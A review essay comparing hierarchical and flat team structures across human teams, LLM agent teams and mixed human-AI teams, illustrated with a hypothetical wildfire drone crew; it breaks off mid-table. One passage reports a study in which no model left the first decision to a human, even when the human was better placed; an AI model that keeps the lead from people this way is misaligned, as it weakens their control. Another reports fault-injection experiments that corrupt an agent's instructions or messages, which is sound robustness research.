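Experiments can separate the effects of a structure from the reasons a team adopted it, which surveys can't easily do. *Knowledge Sharing as a Contingency in the Design of Counterterrorism Organizations* (Nissen and Leweling, 2010) describes an experiment using ELICIT, a computer game in which 17 players investigate an invented terrorist plot. The players have to work out who will attack what, where and when. Each receives four of the 68 clues, in stages over the first ten minutes, which isn't enough to solve the problem alone.

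In the hierarchical version, one leader directed four team leaders, who each had three analysts and one of the four questions. In the "edge" version, nobody had a rank and anybody could work on anything. The name comes from military theory, where it means an organisation that moves power away from the centre. Some teams could also send "postcards" with their best guesses at the answer. Four teams played four times each. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher speed score means a faster answer.

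| | Edge, speed | Hierarchy, speed | Edge, accuracy | Hierarchy, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With postcards | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Without postcards | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Overall, the edge teams were faster than the hierarchical teams (0.47 against 0.33) and about as accurate. Their speed advantage came entirely from the games with postcards. Sharing guesses improved accuracy under both structures but slowed only the hierarchical teams.

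The experiment compares the structures better in the games with postcards, because two teams played these under both structures, in opposite orders. Without postcards, one team always played as an edge and another always as a hierarchy, so any difference could be due to the people. Sixteen games with 17 players could have produced 272 answers, but the analysis includes only 210, and 54 of the 62 missing answers are from games without postcards. Nissen and Leweling also treated each player's answer as independent evidence, although players who share clues tend to be right or wrong together. With only four teams, the results are much less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

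In a related experiment, the better structure depended on trust. *Trust-Mistrust as a Design Contingency* (Powley and Nissen, 2009) describes how 136 military officers and government employees played in groups of 17. Some groups read that their members were able and shared information freely. Others read that their members often withheld information and that they should "be wary of moles and free-riders". The trusting edge groups were the fastest and most accurate. Among the mistrustful groups, hierarchies were faster than edge groups and about as accurate.

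Structure and trust together accounted for about 20% of the differences in players' speed and 12% of those in accuracy. The interaction between the two was strong for speed (F = 30.7, p < 0.001), but there were only two groups for each combination, and the analysis again counted individuals rather than groups. The hierarchies were also faster when members distrusted one another than when they trusted one another. This is strange enough that Powley and Nissen want someone to repeat the experiment and check that the messages changed how much people trusted each other.

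The software in that experiment also restricted what hierarchical players could see. Analysts working on "who" could read only the "who" screen, while edge players could read all four. A hierarchy in which everyone could read all four screens might have done as well as the edge groups, so the experiment tests access to information as much as rank. The edge groups were flat, so the experiments can't show how a team performs when the right to overrule passes from one member to another.

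### Specialists under pressure

Urban, Bowers and colleagues (1993), in *Effects of Workload on Communication Processes in Decision Making Teams*, varied how 36 five-person teams divided the work in a simulated defence against approaching targets. Members had to watch for targets, share out resources and shoot. In "non-hierarchical" teams, everybody could do all three jobs. In "hierarchical" teams, each person had a fixed speciality, and resources moved along a fixed route. A third group used a "product" structure, a management term for making each unit responsible for one kind of output.

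The specialists and the all-rounders earned similar scores, and the product teams earned clearly less (F = 19.64, p < 0.001). Specialists and all-rounders dealt with targets equally quickly when the workload was light, but the specialists were slower when it was heavy, presumably because a chain of specialists can go only as fast as its busiest member. The all-rounders were the slowest of the three groups to react to warning lights that they had to watch at the same time, so their flexibility may have taken up some of their attention.

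Among the non-hierarchical and product teams, those that performed better asked and answered fewer questions, especially under heavy workload. They may have anticipated one another's needs, but it is equally possible that teams in trouble had more to ask about. When the researchers increased the workload, members' own ratings of it didn't rise overall, which makes it harder to say how much pressure they felt.

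In this study, "hierarchical" means a fixed division of labour and gives nobody the right to overrule anybody, so the results are not a verdict on chains of command. A later article, *Workload, Team Structure, And Communication In Team Performance* (Urban, Bowers and colleagues, 1995), covers 24 teams and only the non-hierarchical and product structures. The product teams again did relatively badly, particularly under high workload.

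*Effects Of Workload And Structure On Team Processes And Performance* reports an experiment in which time pressure harmed teams significantly more than a greater demand for resources did. A commander might therefore do more good by giving the drones a few extra minutes, for example with an early firebreak, than by sending a ninth drone.

### Keeping time and solving problems

Letting one person decide for the rest can suit even a highly interdependent team, although Thompson holds that the more closely members depend on one another, the more they should adjust to one another. Few groups are as interdependent as a symphony orchestra, and in the German survey directive conductors tended to have the better orchestras. A rowing eight is an even clearer case, because the cox steers, the rower in the stroke seat sets the rhythm, and nobody discusses either during the race.

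Part of the explanation is that people depend on one another for different things. Rowers need a common rhythm, and within limits, having the same rhythm matters more than which one they choose. A single source is good at providing that. Suppose all eight drones have to drop their water at once to knock down an intense fire. If each drone copies its neighbour after 0.2 seconds, the eighth drop comes 1.4 seconds after the first. If all eight respond to one signal, they drop almost together. They could also agree on a time beforehand and use their clocks, so that no signal is needed.

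The ELICIT players had a different problem. It had a right answer, but the 68 clues to it were spread across 17 people. Anyone who gave firm direction while holding only four clues would have been guessing. The fire team faces this kind of problem when one lead knows the hillside, another can see the sparks and the planning agent has the forecast.

Thompson's argument alone doesn't justify heterarchy either. It shows that members should exchange information directly, which they can do under one boss. Concluding that the lead should change requires the further premise that whoever has the information should have the right to decide. This premise is convincing when the information would take too long to send, or when the person at the top wouldn't understand it. Otherwise, a commander can listen to everyone and still make the decision.

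This distinction could explain why Greer and colleagues found no effect of interdependence, since a general measure of it would group rowing crews with detectives. The theory could also be wrong. A fair test would give the same teams a timing task and a puzzle under both structures, which none of the experiments above did.

### Weighing the conditions

The experiments provide little evidence about the consequences of errors, but simple arithmetic helps. Suppose each of the fire team's three people independently has a 10% chance of approving a drop that should not go ahead and a 10% chance of rejecting one that should. If all three review each drop and any one of them can approve it alone, a bad drop goes ahead 27% of the time. If all three have to agree, a bad drop goes ahead only 0.1% of the time, but they block 27% of the good drops. Requiring everyone's consent therefore makes sense near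 people, where a bad drop could kill someone, but much less sense on an empty hillside. This applies in both hierarchies and heterarchies.

Unreliable communication hampers either structure, so both need an agreed plan to fall back on.

The conditions can favour different structures at the same time. At dusk, the fire team's expertise is spread across several members, which favours passing the lead around, but its radio is failing, which makes that harder.

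| Condition | What it favours | How good the support is |
|---|---|---|
| **Complexity** | High: local decisions in groups that can work alone. Low: jobs assigned in advance. | Weak. Galbraith and Perrow argue well for it, but Greer and colleagues found no reliable effect, and the ratings by Stensrud and colleagues are mixed. |
| **Pace** | Slow change: plans made at the top. Fast change: adjustment during the work. No time to talk: standing rules and whoever is closest. | Weak. Time pressure clearly harms teams, but the evidence on which structure copes best is mostly expert opinion. |
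| **Coupling** | Tight: one source of timing, or a rule that everyone follows at once. Loose: either structure. | Weak to moderate. Perrow's argument and the orchestra survey agree, but the survey shows only a correlation. |
| **Communication** | Good links between members who trust one another: a flat team or heterarchy. Poor links: an agreed plan with local discretion. | Moderate for good links, from two ELICIT experiments with few teams. Mostly reasoning for poor links. |
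| **Spread of expertise** | Spread out: a weaker ranking, or a lead that goes to whoever knows most. Concentrated: a hierarchy under the expert. | Moderate. In the meta-analysis by Greer and colleagues, hierarchy did more harm where skills differed. They didn't test changing the lead. |
| **Cost of error** | High: more than one consent for actions that nobody can undo, under either structure. Low: freedom to act alone. | Arithmetic that assumes independent mistakes. None of the experiments above varied it. |

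## Tests of team structure with machine members

Most of the evidence on which structure suits which operation comes from all-human teams. In an experiment for the US Air Force, Frost and colleagues compared two structures in a team of an operator and a teammate, who defended a base with twelve simulated vehicles. The teammate was either a person or a supposedly autonomous agent played by a hidden person. In one structure the operator assigned every task, and in the other the members had roles fixed in advance. Missions were of low or high complexity.

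### What the base-defence experiment can show

The early results covered workload, awareness of the situation and tasks sent back, and all three are hard to interpret. Fixed roles could lower the operator's workload simply by moving work to the teammate. They could also lower the operator's awareness, because an operator who doesn't assign a task has less reason to follow it. This does harm only if the operator later needs to know about the task. A task may be sent back because it was badly assigned, or because the members are correcting one another as they should.

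The results were preliminary, and even a full set of data would support only limited conclusions, because the harder mission always came second. By then the operators had practised and may also have been tired, so any difference between the missions mixes the effects of complexity and order. If complexity adds ten points to a workload score and practice takes off six, the experiment will show a rise of four. Comparing the two arrangements within one mission avoids most of this problem, but an arrangement that takes longer to learn would still tend to look better in the complex mission because that mission came later.

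Having a hidden person play the machine is a respectable technique, and the French researchers who studied fighter pilots used it too. It shows how people treat a teammate they believe to be a machine, but it gives little evidence of how they would perform with a real machine, which might misunderstand a request that the hidden person understood at once.

The experiment also didn't include a full heterarchy. Fixed roles are set before the mission and stay the same whatever happens, so Frost and colleagues compared coordination during the work with coordination in advance. A test of a changing lead would need a third arrangement, in which the right to assign vehicles might pass to the teammate whenever an attack came from the teammate's side of the base. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes STAR-SKY, a testbed for studying how to shift tasks between people and machines as conditions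 change. STAR-SKY might support such a test, but its first data come from a pilot study.

### One agent or a team

Teams of language-model agents are much easier to study, because researchers can run the same team on the same task hundreds of times. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways of organising agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six kinds of task, for 260 combinations in all. The five designs were:

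- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers together without checking them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator, which is an agent that directs others, divides up the task and combines the results.
- **Decentralised:** all the agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

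The centralised team is a small hierarchy and the decentralised one is flat. The hybrid is a hierarchy whose members also communicate directly with their peers. None of the three structures allows leadership to change with the situation.

The table shows the single agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much better or worse three kinds of team did relative to it.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
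|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 0.318 | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 0.629 | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 0.522 | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 0.568 | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth task, which involved typing commands to a computer, the centralised team did 19.2% worse than a single agent.

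The kind of task mattered far more than whether a boss directed the agents or they debated. In the financial work, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The crafting tasks didn't divide like that. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. The centralised team split the job among three agents, but only the third did anything necessary. The first researched the recipe, which took an instant, and the second checked the inventory, which everyone could already see.

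This fits Thompson's patterns of interdependence fairly well, since the financial work is mostly pooled and the crafting is sequential. Using eight drones instead of one speeds up a hillside search but doesn't make refilling a single tank eight times faster.

Kim and colleagues gave every design about the same total number of tokens, on average 4,800 per attempt. This made the comparison fair on cost but put teams at a disadvantage because they took more turns. A centralised team averaged 27.7 turns and a single agent 7.2, so the team had roughly 170 tokens per turn and the single agent 670. Anthropic's research system, by contrast, achieved its large gain while using many times more tokens than a chat. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites another experiment in which single agents matched or beat several kinds of team on multi-step reasoning with equal budgets. Neither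 equal-budget result settles whether a fire crew should use a team, since the crew would willingly pay for extra tokens if eight drones working at once put the fire out sooner.

The best-supported finding is that once a single agent scored above about 0.45, adding more agents brought little or no gain and often did harm. Office work is a partial exception, since the decentralised team still gained 5.6%. If this ceiling holds for newer models, which score higher, teams will be worth using for fewer tasks of this kind. Kim and colleagues tested their formula on newer models in the web-research task, where its predictions of team scores were off by about 0.06 on average. The formula also predicted the best design for 87% of combinations not used to fit it, but it predicted scores poorly on an entirely new kind of task.

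Another finding looks less secure. Teams seemed to lose more on tasks that involve many tools, such as search engines and file editors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the study, with 180 combinations, in which the coefficient for this effect was −0.267. With 260 combinations it shrank to −0.096, and it was no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues accounted for the tendency of results from the same task to be similar.

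The researchers also mixed strong and weak models in the same web-research team. Centralised teams did better on this task with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, the first arrangement also scored higher than a team of only strong models (0.42 against 0.32), but this did not happen with the other companies' models.

### How errors spread

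Kim and colleagues used the agents' records to estimate how much teams "amplify" errors relative to a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures support central control less strongly than they seem to, because they measure the extra work that failures of coordination cause, not how many more tasks a team gets wrong. Teams failed at the whole task only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification factor by itself also didn't help to predict a team's score once Kim and colleagues had taken the team's other features into account.

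The types of error are more informative:

| Share of errors by type | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Forgetting something already established | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Failures of coordination | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Independent agents never talk, so they can't misunderstand one another, but nobody catches their mistakes. An orchestrator that reads everything is good at noticing when one worker has forgotten what another found, and peers who debate do nearly as well. The hybrid had the most coordination failures, 12.4%, and took 44.3 turns. Adding sideways links to a chain of command may therefore not give a team the best of both structures. The links need rules of their own, or members will get one instruction from the boss and a different suggestion from a colleague.

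The independent teams had an unusually bad setup because the last step only concatenated their answers. A simple vote might have removed many of the errors without a boss or debate.

### A faulty member and a lost message

In Kim's experiment the agents made their own mistakes, but Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced faults deliberately in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. They either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or altered its messages on their way to the others. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging text.

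Hierarchical teams lost 5.5% of their performance, flat teams lost 10.5%, and linear teams, in which each agent passes its work to the next, lost 23.7%. The largest loss was in programming, at about 23%, where one wrong line can stop a program from working. The loss was less than 5% in translation, where a text with one clumsy phrase is still mostly right.

Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchy's success to a senior agent that sees several versions of the answer. In one of their two hierarchical systems, for example, two debaters argue and a judge decides. If one debater is faulty, the judge still has the other's answer. That advantage comes from having two debaters as much as from having a judge. The flat systems were also odd examples of flat teams, since one was a pair of agents and the other was a single model playing several characters.

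More importantly, the faulty agent was always a worker, never the agent who gave the final answer. Testing a hierarchy only with a sound agent at the top makes it look safer than it may be, since a faulty judge could have overruled two correct debaters.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, with a strong result in the opposite direction. The experiment interfered only with the messages between agents, which disappeared, arrived late or lost part of their content. Over more than 29,000 runs, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks with these faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

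The large gap between the structures came almost entirely from faults in the final handover of evidence to the agent that checks or decides. With faults there, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher when the message vanished and about 42 points higher when its content was corrupted. In the flat team, the deciding agent could often get the same evidence by another route. When the fault hit a request for action, or an observation on its way back, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points.

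The two experiments gave conflicting results about hierarchy, but in both of them a backup protected the team. Huang's judge had a second answer, and Zhou's flat team had a second route. If a drone wrongly reports that the road is clear, a lead who also has another drone's picture may catch the mistake. If a correct report of sparks never reaches the western lead, a second drone that can report to that lead directly solves the problem. A team can have both safeguards without changing who may overrule whom. Neither helps if the same fault affects both copies, as when two drones in the same smoke both fail to see the road. Zhou and colleagues found this limit when they tried to restore lost evidence.

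Among the runs that failed, changing to a flat structure, which provided a second route, rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%, while changing to a better model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from Jia and colleagues, who found that stronger models weren't always more robust. Designs that sent results back for correction withstood more than 40% of the faults that made a linear team fail.

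In about a fifth of the failed runs that Zhou and colleagues could check fully, there was no sign at the time that anything was wrong. Among failures where a message had lost only part of its content, the share was 76.2%. A plan that relies on members noticing when contact breaks can miss these failures. For example, the fire team's rule for a drone that loses its lead doesn't help a drone that receives "drop at the barn" when the lead said "drop at the barn once the crew is out".

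### The right to send work back

Most of these comparisons change several things at once, such as the number of agents, their instructions and who talks to whom. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) came closer to changing only authority. Their teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and wrote business reports on 43 laptops from product listings and customer reviews. In the hierarchical version, the manager could reject a worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per report. In the flat version, the manager passed the work along and could only comment. Both versions used the same models in the same roles, and each produced one report per laptop.

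Five AI judges rated the flat teams' reports slightly more useful than the hierarchical teams' reports, with averages of 4.72 and 4.62 out of 5, and a little clearer. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens. Nearly all the reports from both kinds of team were correct on facts that a program could check, such as the amount of memory.

The damage seems to happen during revision. The hierarchical writer's first draft was about the same as the flat team's report. When the manager ordered changes, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and added words like "may" and "could", so the final reports contained 53% more of them. In the 11 cases where the manager never sent anything back, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

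A difference of a tenth of a point is small, and the judges often disagreed about how good a report was. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which was which, and they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 cases where they chose one, which is close to chance. The extra uses of "may" might also be honest caution, which a reader deciding whether to stock a laptop could appreciate. The managers also differed in more than authority, since the hierarchical manager read everything the team had written and the flat manager read only the latest contribution.

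Still, the experiment helps explain why sending work back compensated for faults in Jia's experiment but made these reports worse. Agachan and colleagues argue that a manager's right to demand revision helps when the manager can verify that something is wrong and hurts when the manager can only offer an opinion. For example, a lead who sees on the map that a drone is heading for the wrong barn should order a change, but one who only thinks the search pattern could be tidier should probably leave it alone.

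The same distinction may explain some other conflicting results. Agachan and colleagues cite one study in which flat teams did better on common sense and social reasoning, and another in which hierarchical teams did better on reading comprehension, where a supervisor can easily check a short answer. But it doesn't explain every conflict, because *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) points to systems that got opposite results on the same kind of task, one with a single supervisor and one without.

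*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues most strongly against fixed structures. It reports that agents that organise themselves outperform teams with designed structures, in experiments with up to 256 agents. It also tests the effect of losing important members. The self-organised teams are closer to a heterarchy than anything Kim and colleagues tried, because the agents choose their own roles. AI models judged the quality of the work here too, so the result may partly reflect biases in their judgements.

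### How teams perform with people on them

There is much less research on mixed teams. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) notes that most studies have paired one person with one agent. A pair has only one relationship to organise, so these studies can't show much about chains of command or passing leadership around a group. The same paper sorts machine agents into followers, peers with an equal say, and leaders, which is a convenient way to arrange the results.

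The most encouraging result for teams led by a machine comes from a preregistered experiment by Zohrehvand, Doshi and Gulati, as described by Agachan and colleagues. An AI manager that coordinated people only by communicating with them raised their team's performance. In the laptop reports, by contrast, the workers were AI agents and the manager's interventions did harm. People may be better than AI agents at using a manager's remarks selectively. It may also matter that this manager worked through communication alone.

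Coaching is a milder form of machine leadership. *Teaming in the AI Era* (2025) describes an AI agent that gave feedback to teams of three on the messaging service Slack. In preliminary results from 54 participants, teams that received feedback showed better engagement than teams that didn't, but the two groups' task scores were nearly the same, at 60.4% and 62%.

Machines that work beside people have done less well. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams performed worse with an AI member than with only people, even though a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". The difference was clearest on the harder tasks and not significant on the easy ones. All-human teams also gained more from experience. This suggests that believing a teammate is a machine can be enough to make a team perform worse. If operators in Frost's experiment did worse with the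 "autonomous" teammate, the label could be the reason. But an expert pretending to be a machine may behave unlike an ordinary colleague, so the label is probably not the whole explanation.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports on experiments in which people made advertisements with a human or an AI partner. Messages about the task were more strongly associated with better advertisements when the partner was an AI. For friendly, personal messages, the association with quality was less favorable with an AI than with a person. Being pleasant to a colleague may have later benefits that being pleasant to a program does not.

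The experiment closest to the fire team put a machine under a human commander. In *When robots reshape teams*, search-and-rescue teams had a mission commander, a safety officer and a navigator. Teams with a human navigator found 4.72 victims on average, and teams with a robot navigator found 4.21. The difference was not significant (p = 0.18), but a calculation from the published statistics shows that the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the robot teams to about 1.3 fewer victims found per search.

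### Whether people accept machine leaders and colleagues

Acceptance doesn't follow performance closely. The commanders in the search-and-rescue experiment trusted the navigator significantly less when the team had a robot, although the teams' results and the commanders' reported workload did not differ significantly. The safety officers' trust did not drop significantly. Perhaps the commanders had more to lose from a mistake because they had to rely on the navigator's information to make decisions.

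*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, finds that people often judge the team and the AI separately. Early acceptance tends to be highest when responsibility is shared. It drops when the AI seems to be doing too much of the job, even among people who agree that it could be useful, though colleagues' recommendations and the option to override the machine reduce the drop. The review suggests starting a machine in a supporting role and giving it more responsibility as people come to trust it. A fire service could do this over a season, but the process is too slow when somebody has to take over the road within a minute.

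People also show some of the same prejudices toward AI managers as toward human ones. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) found this for gender in an experiment where participants solved a problem in teams and a manager then chose the best player for a £0.50 bonus. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) used a similar procedure in which teams of three tried to identify a robber. The managers in both experiments judged people's work but didn't direct it, so the results show how people react to a machine's evaluation, not whether they would follow its orders.

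In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people preferred AI partners that complemented their actions, let them contribute and tended to defer to them. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) tested models in a game where either the model or a human-controlled character had the shorter route to the goal, or their routes were equal. The model could act itself, guide the human or leave the decision to the human. No model left the first decision to the human in any condition, even when the human had the shorter route. A heterarchy needs members who will give up the lead as well as take it. Designers can make a model give up the lead by rule, but on this evidence they shouldn't expect it to do so unprompted.

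The role people want can also change during a task. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) uses hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner names a type of piece and the other decides how to move it. Participants chose their role on every turn. Their gaze, their emotional expressions and the state of the game helped a program predict when they would switch. However, the person always had the right to choose the role, so the AI partner never fully had the lead.

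### From agent teams to mixed teams

The agents in these experiments agree on many things that people might not. The clearest lessons from the agent-only work are that a task is worth sharing only if it divides well, that a second source of information protects a team from faults, and that a supervisor should intervene when there is something to check. All three lessons are sensible enough to apply to people, but the numbers attached to them may not apply.

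Speed is the most obvious problem. A centralised team in Kim's study exchanged its 27.7 turns quickly. If a human sector lead took part in only ten of those turns and spent 15 seconds on each, those ten alone would take two and a half minutes. Counting tokens can therefore make a structure look efficient even when it requires a lot of human attention.

Agents also don't get tired or bored, and researchers can start each run with a fresh copy, which avoids the problem with order in Frost's experiment. But results from agents can't show whether a structure still works after human leads have been approving water drops for eight hours. People also improve with practice, so a structure that looks clumsy on the first day may be the best one by the end of the season.

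Trust affects whether a second source protects a team. An agent that receives two conflicting reports will usually process both, but a commander who distrusts the robot may ignore its report and keep the human navigator's, which leaves the team with one source. Too much trust can have the same effect, if a lead stops looking at the second picture because the first drone has been right all afternoon.

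People and models may also respond differently to orders. The model writers in the laptop experiment gave way to their manager by making their claims vaguer, although they faced no penalty for refusing. A firefighter might argue, comply and resent it, or quietly do the job the old way. A designer who trained only on agent teams would learn how to prevent hedging, but other problems are more pressing at a fire.

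In a mixed team, a person also has to answer for the result. *AI is Here to Stay*, an article on leadership, adds that whoever supervises an AI leader needs to understand in some detail how it works. The agent-only experiments don't include this requirement. A person who had to follow a decentralised debate well enough to explain its outcome would probably slow it down.

There is some evidence that results from teams of AI agents carry over to human teams. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) asked people to lead groups of AI agents, and also assigned them repeatedly and at random to lead groups of people. Those who got good results from the agents tended to improve the human teams too. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and took more turns in conversation. The design is strong, and the findings suggest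 that a fire service could use AI agents to train or select sector leads. But the study compares one leader with another, so it can't show whether either kind of team would have done better with no leader, or with a different leader for each problem.

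## Changing structure during an operation

A team can change its structure during an operation. Some researchers claim that the most reliable organisations switch between a chain of command for ordinary work and a looser arrangement for busy periods. The evidence comes mostly from field studies in which researchers watched aircraft carrier crews, firefighters and trauma teams at work and interviewed them. In all of these studies, leadership passes between team members, but it doesn't always shift in the same direction when conditions become dangerous.

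### Flattening on the flight deck

For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed two American aircraft carriers, under four captains in all, through training and across the Pacific. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third carrier.

An aircraft carrier is formally a steep hierarchy. The researchers expected salutes and formal orders, and often saw them, but not during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt flights immediately when something is wrong. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being mistaken, and they often congratulate one who was right. Officers plan the next day's flights by arguing with other units in person and by telephone, and they appeal to a superior only when they get stuck, which is rare. One senior officer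 described these arrangements as "overlays" on the formal organisation, which change with the task.

Rank still helps because it is stable. Rochlin and colleagues rarely saw officers hoard information or undermine one another, which they attribute partly to a ranking that everybody can predict. This fits the finding by Greer and colleagues that hierarchy does more harm in teams whose ranking can change.

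Before each landing, crews must set four engines that control the cables for stopping the aircraft. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the Enterprise 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. But as many as a dozen people may be listening for mistakes in those settings, so cross-checking probably explains much of this safety record. The researchers also chose organisations that rarely fail, and can't say whether less reliable ones flatten in the same way. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies covered parts of organisations, such as flight operations, which don't necessarily represent the whole.

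The right to object is not enough by itself either. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) notes that two crew members whose jobs required them to question their captain's actions didn't do so.

The often repeated observation that air traffic control flattens under stress comes from the same research project. In 1991 La Porte and Paula Consolini described how controllers work by rank and standard procedure in quiet periods but rely more on skill when traffic builds up. Colleagues then gather around a busy controller to offer an extra pair of eyes. "Under stress" is a loose summary, because the flattening happens in busy periods, and they also described a third mode, for emergencies, in which people take up duties they have rehearsed. Flattening also needs spare people, and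 in Zurich in 2002 the controller's only colleague had gone to rest.

### Trauma teams go the other way

In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied an American trauma centre that treats more than 7,000 patients a year. They interviewed 33 staff and spent over 250 hours watching the treatment of about 175 patients. Three doctors can lead a team there: the attending surgeon, who is the most senior; the fellow, who has recently finished specialist training; and the resident, who is still in training and may have arrived that week. Only one actively leads at any moment.

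In one case, leadership passed from the fellow to the attending physician and back within minutes. The attending was sitting eight feet from the bed while the fellow ran the team. When the patient moaned, the attending walked over, questioned the fellow, ordered some tests and went back to the chair.

The more urgent or unfamiliar the case, the more likely a senior doctor was to take over. In routine cases the seniors stepped back so that the juniors could learn. The flight deck works the opposite way, with decisions moving to lower ranks when work is fast and dangerous. Yun, Faraj and colleagues (2003), in *Team leadership and coordination in trauma resuscitation*, similarly found after six months of fieldwork that directive leadership worked better for severe injuries and for inexperienced teams. Yan Xiao worked on both studies, so they aren't wholly independent.

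The most likely explanation for the difference is who knows more about the situation. A sailor who sees a loose cable knows something the captain doesn't. In the trauma bay, the attending sees the same patient as the resident but understands more. In both cases the person who knows most leads, but that person is at the bottom of the first hierarchy and at the top of the second. When the wind turns, a fire commander with thirty years' experience and a clear view should probably take over from two new sector leads, but a commander whose view is blocked by a ridge should leave them in charge.

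Klein and colleagues studied one centre, didn't compare better teams with worse ones, and don't claim that the system is the best for trauma care. In the second round of interviews, they showed people their tentative conclusions and asked whether these were accurate. About 40% said the conclusions were entirely accurate and the rest suggested changes, but asking this way encourages agreement.

### Firefighters and the incident command system

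The incident command system is the standard way for American emergency services to organise a response. Its command tree has predefined roles and grows as more crews arrive. In San Diego, for example, the incident commander sets the objectives, assigns the crews and keeps track of them all (San Diego Fire-Rescue Department's *Command Procedures*, 2025).

In 2001 Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, who had also worked on the carrier study, published an inductive study of one fire department, meaning that they built a theory from what they found rather than testing one. They wanted to know how such a bureaucratic system could be so flexible. Klein and colleagues summarise three of the mechanisms they identified, which the wildfire team can illustrate:

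- **Role switching:** the commander moves the eastern lead from directing drones to organising the evacuation.
- **Constrained improvisation:** an experienced lead may choose how to hold the road, within limits.
- **Authority migrating:** the western lead knows where the old mine shafts are and so decides where people may stand, even though the commander has the higher rank.

The first two leave the ranking as it was. Only the third separates authority from rank.

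The system can also grow too large. FireRescue1, a trade publication, draws on Bigley and Roberts to warn that leaders can fill so many positions on the organisation chart that too few people are left to fight the fire. In a team with three people, one additional supervisor would be a third of the human workforce.

### Is a hierarchy with exceptions still a hierarchy?

A sceptic could say that none of these organisations really changes structure. Each has a permanent chain of command, and on this view the "second structure" is only those at the top sometimes delegating the lead to others.

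The objection holds for the trauma centre. One attending told the researchers that "there is a very rigid hierarchy underlying that", in which the attending can always overrule the fellow, and the fellow can always overrule the resident, but never the reverse. The ranking test therefore gives the same result for every patient, whoever is leading. Klein and colleagues also describe the system as hierarchical.

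The flight deck is harder to classify. A sailor can halt flight operations without asking anyone, and superiors can review the decision afterwards. If an officer could order the next launch before anybody had checked the problem, the sailor could only strongly suggest stopping. If the stop stands until someone has checked, the sailor outranks the officer on that one matter, even if superiors criticize the decision later. The carrier would then be a heterarchy in a narrow but important respect. Similarly, when authority moves to a knowledgeable firefighter, the team is a heterarchy in that respect only if the commander cannot take the authority back during a disagreement.

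The usual claim is therefore too broad. The field studies provide good evidence that reliable organisations change who leads, but much less evidence that they change who may overrule whom. The handover from an air traffic controller to TCAS is a better example of a reversal of authority.

The distinction matters most when two members disagree. A resident who thinks the attending is wrong can speak up but has to give way. If the western lead has only delegated authority over the road, the lead can also object but has to give way, no matter how well they know the hillside.

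### Expected and unexpected situations

A team needs to change its structure because, as Boy argues, procedures and automation work well only in the situations their designers foresaw. In other situations, people and machines have to solve the problem together. Boy wants "flexible autonomy" to supplement rigid automation and, in some cases, replace it.

A team can be rigid about some things so that it can be flexible about others. He calls rigidity and flexibility contradictory, but that would be true only if one member had to follow a plan and depart from it at the same moment. Klein and colleagues argue that fixed roles provide enough order for people to improvise without chaos. Strangers can share the work in a trauma bay partly because everyone knows the standard routine for the first ten minutes.

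It also helps to separate the unexpected from the urgent. An engine fire is urgent, but pilots expect that one may happen and have rehearsed what to do. The wildfire team could meet all four combinations:

| | Time to talk | No time to talk |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A drone needs water: follow the plan | Gusts pass 60 km/h: follow the rehearsed emergency rule |
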